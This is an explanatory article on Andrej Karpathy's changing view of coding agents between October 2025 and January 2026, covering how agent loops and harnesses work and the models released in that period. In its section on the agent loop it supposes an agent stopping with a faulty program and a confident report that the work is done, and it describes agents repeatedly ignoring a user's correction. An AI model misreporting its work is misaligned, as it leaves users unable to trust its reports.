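# Andrej Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents, October 2025 to January 2026

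## Who is Andrej Karpathy, and what is a coding agent?

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher who changed his assessment of how useful coding agents were to him over the winter of 2025–26. A coding agent is software that takes a task described in words and works on it by repeatedly reading files, editing code, and running commands and tests. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 17 October 2025, Karpathy said such agents had been "not net useful" on his latest project. On 26 January 2026, he wrote on X that he had done about 80% of his coding through agents since December. The news site The Decoder compared the two statements in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* and called the change a dramatic reversal.

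### Karpathy's career

By the time of the interview, Karpathy had worked in AI for about fifteen years. According to his website, he earned a degree at Toronto, where he sat in on classes taught by the neural-network pioneer Geoff Hinton. During his doctorate at Stanford, he designed the university's first deep learning course and was its main instructor. Enrolment grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was a founding member of OpenAI and a research scientist there until 2017, then spent five years as Tesla's director of AI, leading the computer vision team behind the Autopilot driver-assistance system. In 2023 he returned to OpenAI for about a year and built a team that worked on training methods and synthetic training data.

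After that he started an education company, Eureka Labs (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*). He was running it in both October 2025 and January 2026, so he didn't work for a company that sold a coding agent at either time. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which makes one of the two agents he used most. Nearly two million people follow him on X. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes him as one of the few people in AI with credibility in research, industry and education.

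Karpathy's experience makes his views on how models work and where they fail more credible, but his daily work is less typical of programmers. Much of the code he writes is small, unusually tidy teaching material. He also told Patel that building something from scratch is the only way to find out what you don't understand, which gives him a reason to write code by hand that a programmer with a deadline may not have. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks it was too early for anyone to attempt that project.

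He was not a sceptic about programming in plain language either. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, he posted that English was "the hot new programming language", according to Communications of the ACM. In February 2025 he coined the term "vibe coding" for having a model write code and accepting it without careful reading. In the original post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his weblog, Karpathy described dictating his requests, accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back in without comment. Collins Dictionary made the phrase its Word of the Year, and many people came to use it for any programming with a model's help. In March 2025, however, Karpathy told Willison that he rarely went "full out" himself, and that he usually still looked at the code and added complexity slowly.

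### Three ways of working with a model

In his two statements, Karpathy compares different ways of using the same technology, the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, including computer code. Programmers in 2025 mostly used LLMs through autocomplete, a chatbot or an agent. A small change to a program shows how much these differ. Suppose a program copies photographs from a camera into dated folders and prints a line for every file, and its owner wants a `--quiet` option that turns those lines off. Adding it requires editing the code that reads the program's options, the several places where the program prints, and the tests.

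Autocomplete is a tool in the code editor that suggests the next lines while the programmer types. The owner of the photo program opens the file, scrolls to the code that reads the program's options, and types the first few letters of a new line. The model suggests the rest in grey, and the owner presses tab to accept it. The owner then does the same at each print statement. The programmer decides what to change and where, checks each line as it appears, and runs the program afterwards.

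Karpathy preferred tab completion in 2025. Madan (2025), in *How Andrej Karpathy’s LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity*, summarises a post from that August in which he estimated that it provided about 75% of the help he got from AI. He gave bandwidth as the reason, because placing the cursor at the right spot and typing a few characters specifies both what the programmer wants and where it belongs, and is faster than writing a description in English.

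With a chatbot, the owner pastes the code into a chat window and asks how to add the option. The model returns a rewritten file or a few fragments, with an explanation. It works only from what the owner pasted, and in the plain version of this method it doesn't run anything. The model writes the changes and proposes where they go, but the owner has to copy them into the right files, run the program, and return with the error message if it breaks. Karpathy kept this method for hard questions. He told Patel that when he had twenty minutes to spare, he would paste his entire code base into GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, and treat it as an oracle.

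With an agent, the owner types one request to add a `--quiet` option that turns off the progress lines, and to test it. The agent searches the project, edits the files, runs the tests and reports back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* contrasts agents, which can work across a whole project, with assistants inside the editor that work only from the current file. The owner decides what the option should do, and the agent decides where it goes in the code and writes it. The agent also does some of the checking by running the tests, but the final check is left to the owner, who can read every changed line, just try the option, or accept the result unseen. Only the last of these is vibe coding in the original sense, although Karpathy himself used "vibe coding" and "agents" for the same thing in October.

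Autocomplete and agents can overlap in practice. In June 2025 Karpathy gave a talk about an "autonomy slider", and Latent Space's notes on it use the code editor Cursor as an example, because it offers everything from tab completion to a full agent mode. In his January figures, Karpathy still separated the two. He grouped hand typing with autocomplete, at 80% of his coding in November, and counted agents separately, at 80% in December. So a model was already finishing many of his lines in the autumn, before the shift he reported. In December he also handed over the choice of where the code should go and the writing of its first version. The 75% figure from August can't be used as a baseline for this shift, because it is a share of the help he got from AI, while the January figures are shares of all his coding.

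### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that lets it open files and start programs is called a harness. The two harnesses that matter most here are Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI). Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model and the harness work together in a loop. Michael Bolin, who helps build Codex at OpenAI, describes Codex's loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). For the photo program, the loop would go roughly as follows.

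1. The harness assembles a prompt. It holds standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, a note on the current folder and on what the agent may change there, and the owner's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a piece of text in an agreed format. Here it might be a command that searches the project for print statements. The model may also write out a plan, and Codex has a built-in tool for keeping one up to date.
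3. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.
4. With the text of the files now in the prompt, the model produces edits, and the harness writes them to disk.
5. The next tool call runs the tests. Say that one of them fails, because the program still prints a line when a folder already exists. The failure message goes into the prompt, and the following edit corrects the mistake.
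6. The model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it, for instance that the option now works. The loop ends and control returns to the owner.

The loop stops because of what the model writes, and nothing guarantees that the message is true. If no test had covered the folder that already exists, the agent could have stopped at step 5 with a faulty program and the same confident report. This is why Willison (2025) argues in *Designing agentic loops* that good automated tests greatly increase an agent's value. He recommends agents for problems that have a clear criterion for success and require a lot of tedious trial and error, such as tracking down a failing test or speeding up a slow database query.

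The model keeps nothing between calls, as Willison explains in a later guide, *How coding agents work*, so the harness has to resend the entire conversation each time. If every call adds *t* tokens (the word fragments that models process), then *n* calls send *t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *tn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For a hundred calls, that is about fifty times the length of the final conversation. Caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, avoids most of the extra computation, but the conversation still has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. An agent that does well on a ten-minute job can therefore do worse on a long one.

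The model and the harness can improve separately. A user of Claude Code can switch to a stronger model with one command without changing anything else. The harness can also improve while the model stays the same. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, so the start of the prompt kept changing and the cache stopped working. The fix was in the harness code. Codex also used to shorten a long conversation only when the user typed a command, but later did so automatically. In September 2025, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve almost every command, which Willison found tedious and thought made it much less useful. In later versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the loop is interrupted less often.

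How much the model and the harness each contribute is harder to say. In an interview with Turing Post, Bolin said that the model would "dominate the experience" but that the harness still had a lot of room for innovation. The two are also less independent than their definitions suggest, because OpenAI develops them together and Codex has separate instructions for particular models. When an agent finishes a job it used to botch, a programmer cannot tell from the result alone whether the model improved, the harness improved, or the request was clearer.

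### The "year of agents"

By early autumn 2025 coding agents were in wide use. Anthropic had introduced Claude Code in February, and *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it an instant hit that set expectations for the whole field. OpenAI had followed with the command-line version of Codex in April. On 30 September Willison called the pair "a genuine step change" in how useful models were for producing working code. The industry had promised much more. In January OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said at Davos that ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world that year, such as filling out forms and booking restaurants, according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Days later his colleague Greg Brockman declared 2025 the "Year of AI Agents", as TMTPost reported in *2025 Will Be the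 Year of AI Agents, Says OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Palazzolo and Muppidi later judged his forecast too optimistic in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* Whether the slogan came true depended on the meaning of "agent". Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and by that definition he thought the slogan had come true by October. In his interview that month, Karpathy meant something closer to an employee or an intern.

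## What did he say in October 2025?

Karpathy's October verdict on coding agents came from his work on one project, nanochat, which he released on 13 October 2025. Its code covers every step of building a small system like ChatGPT, from raw text to a web page for chatting with the finished model. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put it at about 8,000 lines, mostly Python with a little Rust. Training a model that can hold a conversation takes four hours and costs roughly $100 on a rented machine with eight high-end graphics processors, at about $24 an hour. Willison called a sample of the model's conversation "almost coherent".

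Karpathy wrote nanochat for teaching. It was to be the final project of his first course at Eureka Labs, and he advised students to put the code on one monitor and rebuild it on the other without copying and pasting. He had already published small programs for the individual steps, and he told Patel that he wasn't sure he had learned anything from combining them. Most of the work went into making the code clean enough for other people to learn from. Unnecessary code does more harm in nanochat than in most software, because students have to read and understand it.

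When someone on X asked how much of the code he had written by hand, Karpathy said it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times", but they hadn't worked well enough and were "net unhelpful". He suggested that the code might be too different from the models' training data. Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can't cut it* reported that he had written all of it by hand. That was nearly right, but he soon named two parts that he had partly left to a model.

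In the post, Karpathy described a few failed attempts during a little more than a month of work, but didn't say which versions of the models he had used or what instructions he had given them. He explained himself at more length to Patel in a conversation that they recorded, by his account, one or two days after the release.

### Why the agents didn't help

Karpathy placed himself between programmers who refuse to use LLMs at all, which he thought was probably no longer right, and those who describe what they want and let an agent build it. He still wrote a lot of code from scratch, let autocomplete finish his lines, and designed the program himself.

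His main complaint about agents was that they treated nanochat like ordinary code. They did well on things that occur often on the internet, because their training data contains many examples. But nanochat was short, and he had arranged it precisely and in his own way. He gave Patel one example, which he warned was "way too technical", about how several processors train one model together.

To train a language model, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of text, the program calculates how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The full list of these values is the gradient, and the program uses it to move every weight a small step towards a lower error. On a machine with eight graphics processors, each processor holds a copy of the model and works on different text, so each one arrives at a different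 gradient. If every processor used only its own gradient, the eight copies would drift apart. The processors therefore have to combine their results into an average before the weights change:

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈) / 8

PyTorch, the software library that nanochat uses, has a standard tool for this called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. Once the programmer wraps the model in DDP, it averages the gradients automatically, starting before the processors have calculated all of them.

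Karpathy left out DDP because he put the averaging inside the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights. In nanochat, each processor receives the averaged gradient for only a share of the weights, updates that share and sends the new values to the other seven, so all eight copies end up identical. This saves memory because each processor stores the optimizer's running averages only for its own share.

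The models kept suggesting DDP anyway. Wrapping the model in DDP on top of his own routine would have averaged the gradients twice. This wouldn't have changed the result, but it would have added traffic between the processors and given students two mechanisms to understand instead of one.

His approach was rare but not unique. A comment in nanochat's code credits one of its two optimizers to an earlier public project, modded-nanogpt. The models' training data may therefore have included some similar code, along with far more programs that used DDP.

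In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it was reasonable for a model to assume that almost nobody writes their own version of DDP. He criticised the model for keeping that assumption after being told otherwise, and said he had repeatedly seen models make the same mistake. Failing to take the correction is a more serious fault than the wrong guess, because a new colleague might also ask where DDP had gone but would need to be told only once.

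Karpathy blamed the models' overreliance on what they had absorbed from the internet. He wanted researchers to find a way to remove some of that knowledge while keeping the problem-solving ability, which he called the "cognitive core". Mowshowitz doubted that knowledge gets in the way and expected a model with much less of it to think worse. The example doesn't settle their disagreement, because a model that followed corrections better could have left Karpathy's routine alone without losing any of its knowledge of DDP.

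Patel pointed out that the techniques in nanochat were mostly in published papers, and perhaps in public code too. He asked whether it was surprising that a model couldn't add one of them, such as RoPE, a method of encoding the order of words. Karpathy replied that the models "know, but they don't fully know". He said they had some knowledge of the technique but couldn't fit it into his code, which had its own style and parts that relied on assumptions about one another.

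Karpathy also complained that the agents cluttered his code with try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that a program can carry on. Software for paying customers needs this protection, since a missing file shouldn't bring down the whole service, but Karpathy's code assumes that the file is there, and he was content for it to stop if it wasn't. The agents also made the code longer and more complicated. Several times they used functions that a library's developers had marked as deprecated, or outdated, which is a defect in any program.

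He also found it annoying to type out what he wanted in English, and repeated his argument from August that autocomplete is faster. This objection applies even to a perfect agent, because a programmer may be able to make a small change in the time it takes to describe it. Mowshowitz had the same experience with prose. By the time he had worked out how to get a model to do a task, he could often have done it himself.

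Karpathy told Patel that he could go in and clean up what the agents had written, but that it was "not net useful". An agent saves time only if describing the task, reading the result and repairing it take less time than writing the code. The agents made more mistakes because his design was unusual, each mistake took longer to repair because of his standards, and autocomplete had already made writing the code himself fast. Mowshowitz guessed that Karpathy had a very high bar for acceptable code and was working on problems that were unusually hard for models. The same agents could easily have saved time for a programmer building an ordinary web shop.

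### Where they did help

Near the start of the interview, Karpathy told Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them "extremely impressive". He recommended agents for boilerplate, the routine code that varies little between programs, and had used a model this way for two parts of nanochat.

After a training run, nanochat produces a report that collects the model's test scores and figures such as the number of lines of code. Karpathy had partly vibe-coded this report, and it worked fine. A mistake there wouldn't have damaged the model, so he didn't have to check the code as strictly.

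The other was the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Karpathy wanted a faster version in Rust, a language that was fairly new to him, and let a model write some of it. He already had tests and a Python version he fully understood, so he could check the new program without being an expert in Rust. The internet also has a lot of Rust code for models to learn from. He concluded that models are very helpful for working in an unfamiliar language.

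The tokenizer was not a trivial part of the project, but it suited an agent because Karpathy had an exact standard for the result. He had to judge for himself whether the main training code was clearly arranged, since tests don't fail when code is longer than it needs to be.

He also valued advice from models more than code from agents. Nanochat was only about 83,000 tokens, so he could paste all of it into GPT-5 Pro. He said the answers were often "not too bad", and surprisingly good compared with those of a year earlier. Because the model only gave advice, a wrong answer left the code unchanged. He told Patel that, overall, "autocomplete is my sweet spot", though he would use an agent for some types of code.

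### The decade of agents

The remark that agents "just don't work" comes nearly half an hour before the interview's discussion of nanochat. Patel opened by asking why Karpathy expected a decade of agents instead of a year. Karpathy said he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. He expected to work with agents for a decade while they gradually improved, and thought it was "going to be wonderful".

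Patel then asked what would take so long. Karpathy answered that an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and asked when Patel would prefer to have Claude or Codex do his employees' work. Karpathy said Patel couldn't do that yet because the agents "just don't work" in such a role.

Karpathy said the agents weren't intelligent enough or sufficiently multimodal, meaning able to handle images and sound as well as text. He said they also couldn't do computer use, which is operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They lacked continual learning, too, which is the ability to retain what someone tells them. An intern would remember the next day that nanochat doesn't use DDP, but a model starts each new conversation without any memory of the last one unless the harness supplies notes.

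He compared the missing step to sleep, during which he thinks the brain turns some of the day's experience into lasting changes. A model might need a similar process that reviews what has happened and stores the useful part in its weights, perhaps in a small extra set of weights for each user. He didn't think longer context windows alone would be enough.

Only some of these gaps had affected his work on nanochat, where an agent needs nothing except text. An agent could become excellent at programming and still be unable to do the rest of an intern's job.

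The ten-year estimate was an intuition. When Patel asked why it wasn't one year or fifty, Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions about AI turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, he said, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He also thought researchers had tried to build complete agents too early more than once, including when OpenAI trained systems to play games.

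His years at Tesla gave him another reason for caution. Later in the interview, according to Mowshowitz's summary, he described self-driving as a "march of nines" that still wasn't over. The phrase refers to the nines in a reliability figure. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but a useful product may need 99.9% or more, and each extra nine takes a lot of work.

Unreliability also adds up over a long task. Business Insider's *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade before AI agents actually work* (2025) paired his remarks with a calculation by Quintin Au of the data company Scale AI. If an agent has a 20% chance of error at each action, it has a 0.8⁵, or about one in three, chance of getting five in a row right. This estimate is too low for a coding agent with good tests, because the agent can notice and correct a mistake before going on. It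 applies better to mistakes that no test catches, such as misunderstanding how the code fits together.

### "Slop" and AI research

At the end of the discussion of nanochat, Karpathy told Patel that the models were "not there", and that the industry was making too big a jump and pretending that "this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." He wondered whether companies were doing this to raise money. "Slop" became his most quoted word, but a few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

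In these sentences he was criticizing the jump from useful assistants to agents that write everything. ITPro's *'It's slop': OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy pours cold water on agentic AI* reported that he had described the output of AI agents as slop. This is a fair reading of the word, since people use "slop" for low-quality material from AI, and he had just called the agents' work on nanochat "a total mess". But it is too broad as a summary of his opinion, because he had also just explained that agents had done the report and the tokenizer well enough for him to keep their code.

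His experience with nanochat also affected his expectations for AI as a whole. Patel brought up the common argument that AI will improve explosively once it can do AI research. If an agent can build an entire application, a million copies of it inside a laboratory could look for ways to improve the next model, which would then be better at finding further improvements. Nanochat is a small example of the code those agents would have to work on, and Karpathy had found agents weakest at that kind of code.

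Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". He said that models were not very good at writing code that had never been written before, which is what people are trying to write when they build new models.

The inference is reasonable, but nanochat is a limited test of it. It mostly arranges known methods in an unusual way, so the agents' failures showed that they had trouble fitting into unfamiliar code, not whether they could find a better method. A research laboratory may also accept ugly code in an experiment if it can measure the result. Karpathy later built a system in which, as Willison described it, a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments on nanochat. Mowshowitz accepted the October evidence as a reason to expect slower progress. He added that models could still speed up AI research considerably by answering questions and helping to debug, although not enough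 to set off a runaway process.

Karpathy saw autocomplete and coding agents as part of the same gradual automation as compilers, code editors and search engines, with no sharp boundary between them. With each step, programmers do less of the low-level work. Better autocomplete was the latest step, and agents were beginning to contribute, though they "go off-rails sometimes".

### The clarifying post

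The interview spread quickly, and by 18 October Karpathy had published a long post on X to explain what he had meant. He had forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about ten years, meaning a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He wrote that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at a San Francisco AI house party or in his readers' Twitter feeds, but still optimistic compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". This implies that the people at the party expected AGI within one or two years. Without the comparison to shorter forecasts, he wrote, ten years should count as very bullish.

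When he discussed agents, he shifted the emphasis from the models to the products around them. Business Insider quoted his complaint that the industry was "overshooting the tooling w.r.t. present capability". He said companies were designing for a future in which fully autonomous programs write all the code in parallel "and humans are useless".

He then described the tool he wanted instead. It would look up a library's documentation, show him that it had used the functions correctly, make fewer assumptions, and ask him when it wasn't sure. He did not want an agent that went away for a while and came back with a thousand lines of code. He wanted to learn and become a better programmer along the way, "not just get served mountains of code that I'm told works". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* also quoted his warning that if companies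 got this wrong, slop would pile up across software and security breaches would become more common.

The post is milder in tone than the interview, and it no longer reads as a flat statement that agents don't work. He kept the ten-year estimate and the charge that the industry was getting ahead of itself. He also emphasized an objection that had been less prominent in the interview, that he didn't want to hand over so much of the work. Better models alone would not remove that objection, because even if an agent wrote a thousand flawless lines, he still wouldn't have thought them through.

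### How people received it

Much of the press treated the interview as a verdict on the whole industry. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) wrote for Fortune that it had sent shockwaves through the tech world. She quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who heads a prediction-market company and thought that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. The podcast host John Coogan spoke of "whiplash", because the AI pioneer Richard Sutton had called LLMs a dead end just weeks earlier. Roytburg also quoted the warning about mountains of slop, but didn't mention that it came from the later post.

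The day before, Fortune had presented the interview as news about jobs. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, addressed employees who feared that agents would replace them, and added figures on companies abandoning plans to cut customer service staff. Karpathy's comparison with an intern is relevant to such jobs, but his detailed evidence came from one unusual programming project, and we can infer little from it about whether an agent can answer a customer's question.

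Other reports gave a more balanced account of his views. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away from matching industry hype* reported that he saw practical benefits in Codex and Claude Code and that he preferred autocomplete. It still counted him among a growing group of critics who considered LLMs useful but fundamentally limited. The newsletter Understanding AI reported both his remark about the decade and what he had acknowledged about the two agents.

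Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, disputed the forecast. He objected to Karpathy's definition of AGI and argued that the question was about whole AI systems, not only the language models inside them. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position of people who opposed the hype. Even that timeline would alarm him, since ten years might not be enough time to prepare.

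Mowshowitz agreed with Karpathy that it was too early to call 2025 the year of the agent, even if one could defend the phrase for coding. But a decade seemed "like an eternity" to him, unless Karpathy meant an agent so capable that it would amount to AGI. He thought the main obstacles outside coding were missing context and specific problems with computer use, and that developers could solve many of them quickly if they worked on them. He also rejected the assumption that AI would change about as much between 2025 and 2035 as it had in the previous ten years, because investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up its own development. He guessed that 2026 might be the true year of the agent.

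## Which models and tools came out in between?

Six major models for coding came out between Karpathy's October interview and his post of 26 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four of them between 12 and 24 November, and OpenAI released the other two on 11 and 18 December. The companies also changed their harnesses, the software around the models, in these weeks, so a programmer who went back to an agent in December had newer versions of both.

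### What he could already use in October

The models available to Karpathy while he wrote nanochat were new. OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers on 7 August (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025) and GPT-5-Codex, a version with further training for work as an agent, on 15 September (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and tests models. Karpathy could have used Sonnet 4.5 only for the last two weeks of his work on nanochat, so some of his failed attempts with coding agents may have involved older models.

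OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5-Codex worked alone for more than 7 hours on large tasks, and Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 kept its focus for more than 30 hours. OpenAI also said that GPT-5-Codex followed a project's written instructions better and produced good code without long notes on style. Karpathy complained in October about ignored corrections and cluttered code, so these launch claims were a poor guide to how an agent would do on nanochat.

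GPT-5 Pro, his adviser on hard questions, cost developers twelve times as much per token as GPT-5.

### Six models in five weeks

On 15 October, around the time Patel and Karpathy were recording, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), this small model matched the older Sonnet 4 at coding. It made agents faster and cheaper, but it didn't improve on the best ones.

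OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November, according to a note in Willison's *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* (2026). On 13 November it released the model to outside developers at GPT-5's price, along with a Codex version (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers*, 2025). GPT-5.1 spent less time than GPT-5 on easy requests, answering a simple question about a command in 2 seconds instead of 10.

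Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai called it Google's best model yet for vibe coding and agents, and Google's *Start building with Gemini 3* announced limited free use. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the next day. It immediately became the default model for Codex subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

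Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. Opus models are Anthropic's large models, and they had been too expensive for many people to use all day. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that the new one cost a third as much per token as its predecessor. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that Anthropic was also removing the special limits on subscribers' use of Opus, and giving users of its higher plans about as many Opus tokens as they had previously had with Sonnet.

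Opus still cost more per token than Sonnet, at $25 per million output tokens compared with $15, but it needed fewer tokens. At medium reasoning effort, it matched Sonnet 4.5's best coding score with 76% fewer output tokens, so the output cost 40% as much (0.24 × 25/15 = 0.4). The saving probably mattered less to Karpathy than to a student paying for each request, but the higher limits helped anyone who wanted to keep an agent running through a working day.

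On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, telling staff to delay advertising in ChatGPT and concentrate on better models, as *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, and paying ChatGPT users began to receive the model that day. Several accounts date the release to November instead, including Willison's post of 4 January 2026 and *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. The difference matters because Karpathy's account depends on the change from November to December.

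OpenAI had promised a version of GPT-5.2 for Codex within weeks, and released it on 18 December. Paying ChatGPT users got access first (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). Anthropic didn't release its next large model, Opus 4.6, until 5 February, ten days after Karpathy's January post.

The makers mostly compared these models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model has to resolve a described issue in a Python code base. The table gives the makers' own results. Techzine reported the result for GPT-5-Codex, TechInformed reported the one for Opus 4.5, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reported the one for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set in four programming languages, on which GPT-5.2 had scored 55.6%.

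| Date | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output), or access | SWE-bench Verified | Claim about long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | GPT-5-Codex | $1.25 / $10 | 74.5% | More than 7 hours of independent work |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | 77.2% | More than 30 hours of focus |
| 12–13 November | GPT-5.1 | $1.25 / $10 | 76.3% | Persistence on difficult tasks |
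| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Free with limits in Google AI Studio | 76.2% | A simulated year of running a vending business |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Paid ChatGPT plans | 77.9% | More than 24 hours on a task |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 80.9% | Longer runs with less intervention |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | 80.0% | Accurate use of very long documents |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex | Paid ChatGPT plans | 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro | Large changes without losing track |

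GPT-5 isn't in the table because it has two scores. OpenAI first reported 74.9%, on the 477 problems it could run, and later 72.8% on all 500.

### How much better were they?

The benchmark scores rose steadily, with no jump large enough to explain Karpathy's change of mind by itself. Opus 4.5 scored 3.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5, which is about 18 more problems out of 500, or a sixth of the number Sonnet failed. If the 500 problems are a random sample of such work, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead between two companies' models means little.

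The companies also ran the test differently. Anthropic's instructions to Sonnet 4.5 recommended using tools more than 100 times, while OpenAI ran Codex-Max at its highest reasoning setting. When Anthropic let Sonnet 4.5 make several attempts and picked the most promising, its score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%, above Opus 4.5's score. Epoch AI's results were lower, at 77% for Opus 4.5, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71% for Sonnet 4.5, but showed a wider gap between the two Claude models.

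Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate on its two-hour entrance exam for performance engineers, who make programs run faster. According to a footnote that The Decoder pointed out, the model had worked on several solutions in parallel and submitted the best. Without this method, it tied with the best human candidate.

These tests are weak evidence about Karpathy's main complaint, because a change can resolve an issue and still be longer than necessary or inconsistent with the surrounding code. Opus 4.5 also couldn't have learned his style from nanochat during training. Its training data ended in May 2025, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), and nanochat came out in October. Any improvement in how the model worked on that code had to come from reading it during the session.

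The claims about long tasks are even harder to compare. The 30 hours claimed for Sonnet 4.5 before the interview exceed the 24 hours OpenAI reported for Codex-Max in November, but The Decoder noted that OpenAI hadn't described the work involved. Both figures also count how long the agent ran, and a slow agent can spend hours on a small job. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long a skilled human would need to do them.

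OpenAI reported one large improvement relevant to long sessions, in long-context recall. In its test, a conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. With conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, the score rose from 29.6% for GPT-5.1 to 77.0% for GPT-5.2. An agent with better recall is more likely to find a correction the user made hours earlier, though it may still not follow it.

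Willison also found the newer models better in daily use. He told LeadDev that they could call tools for hours without performing worse (*Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding*, 2026).

### What changed in the harnesses

Anthropic improved Claude Code's Plan Mode when it released Opus 4.5. In this mode, the agent asks the user questions about the request before it edits anything. For the photo program with the `--quiet` option, it might ask whether to hide error messages too. It then writes a plan to a file called `plan.md`, which the user can change before the agent starts on the code. A wrong assumption is easier to correct in the plan than after the agent has made edits based on it.

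This was close to what Karpathy had asked for in October, a tool that made fewer assumptions and checked with him when it wasn't sure. If the plan for nanochat had included adding DDP, he could have deleted that line. But the feature works only if the model keeps to the plan. Codex already had its built-in to-do list by September.

Sub-agents let a harness divide a job. The main agent starts another run of the loop, with its own context window, and gives it part of the work. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* describes a typical arrangement at the end of 2025, in which one agent starts the tasks and tracks progress while several others write code. Reading forty files to find which ones print messages may add 100,000 tokens to the main agent's prompt, which the harness resends at every step. A sub-agent can read the files instead and return a list of a few hundred tokens, but the main agent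 then has no information about the files beyond that list.

Anthropic already offered tools for coordinating sub-agents in September. In November it said that Opus 4.5 was very effective at managing a team of them. It also brought Claude Code to its desktop app, where a user can run several sessions side by side, such as one to fix bugs and another to update documentation. The sessions are separate, so the user has to make sure their changes fit together.

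Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, matters even for a project as small as nanochat. Opus 4.5 could take in 200,000 tokens. Nanochat's 83,000 would fit, but a long session could use up the remaining 117,000 or so with requests, edits and test results. If each summary takes 10,000 tokens, compaction frees the other 190,000, so a session of 2 million tokens needs about ten summaries, any of which might omit the instruction not to use DDP.

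Claude Code and Codex both had some form of compaction before November. OpenAI listed it as a feature of Codex's command-line version in September, and Willison noted on 19 November that Claude Code already summarised earlier work automatically. Codex-Max was new in that OpenAI had trained it to work across several context windows. OpenAI said the model could stay coherent over millions of tokens in one task. Anthropic also announced compaction in its release notes for 24 November, but for conversations in the Claude chat app.

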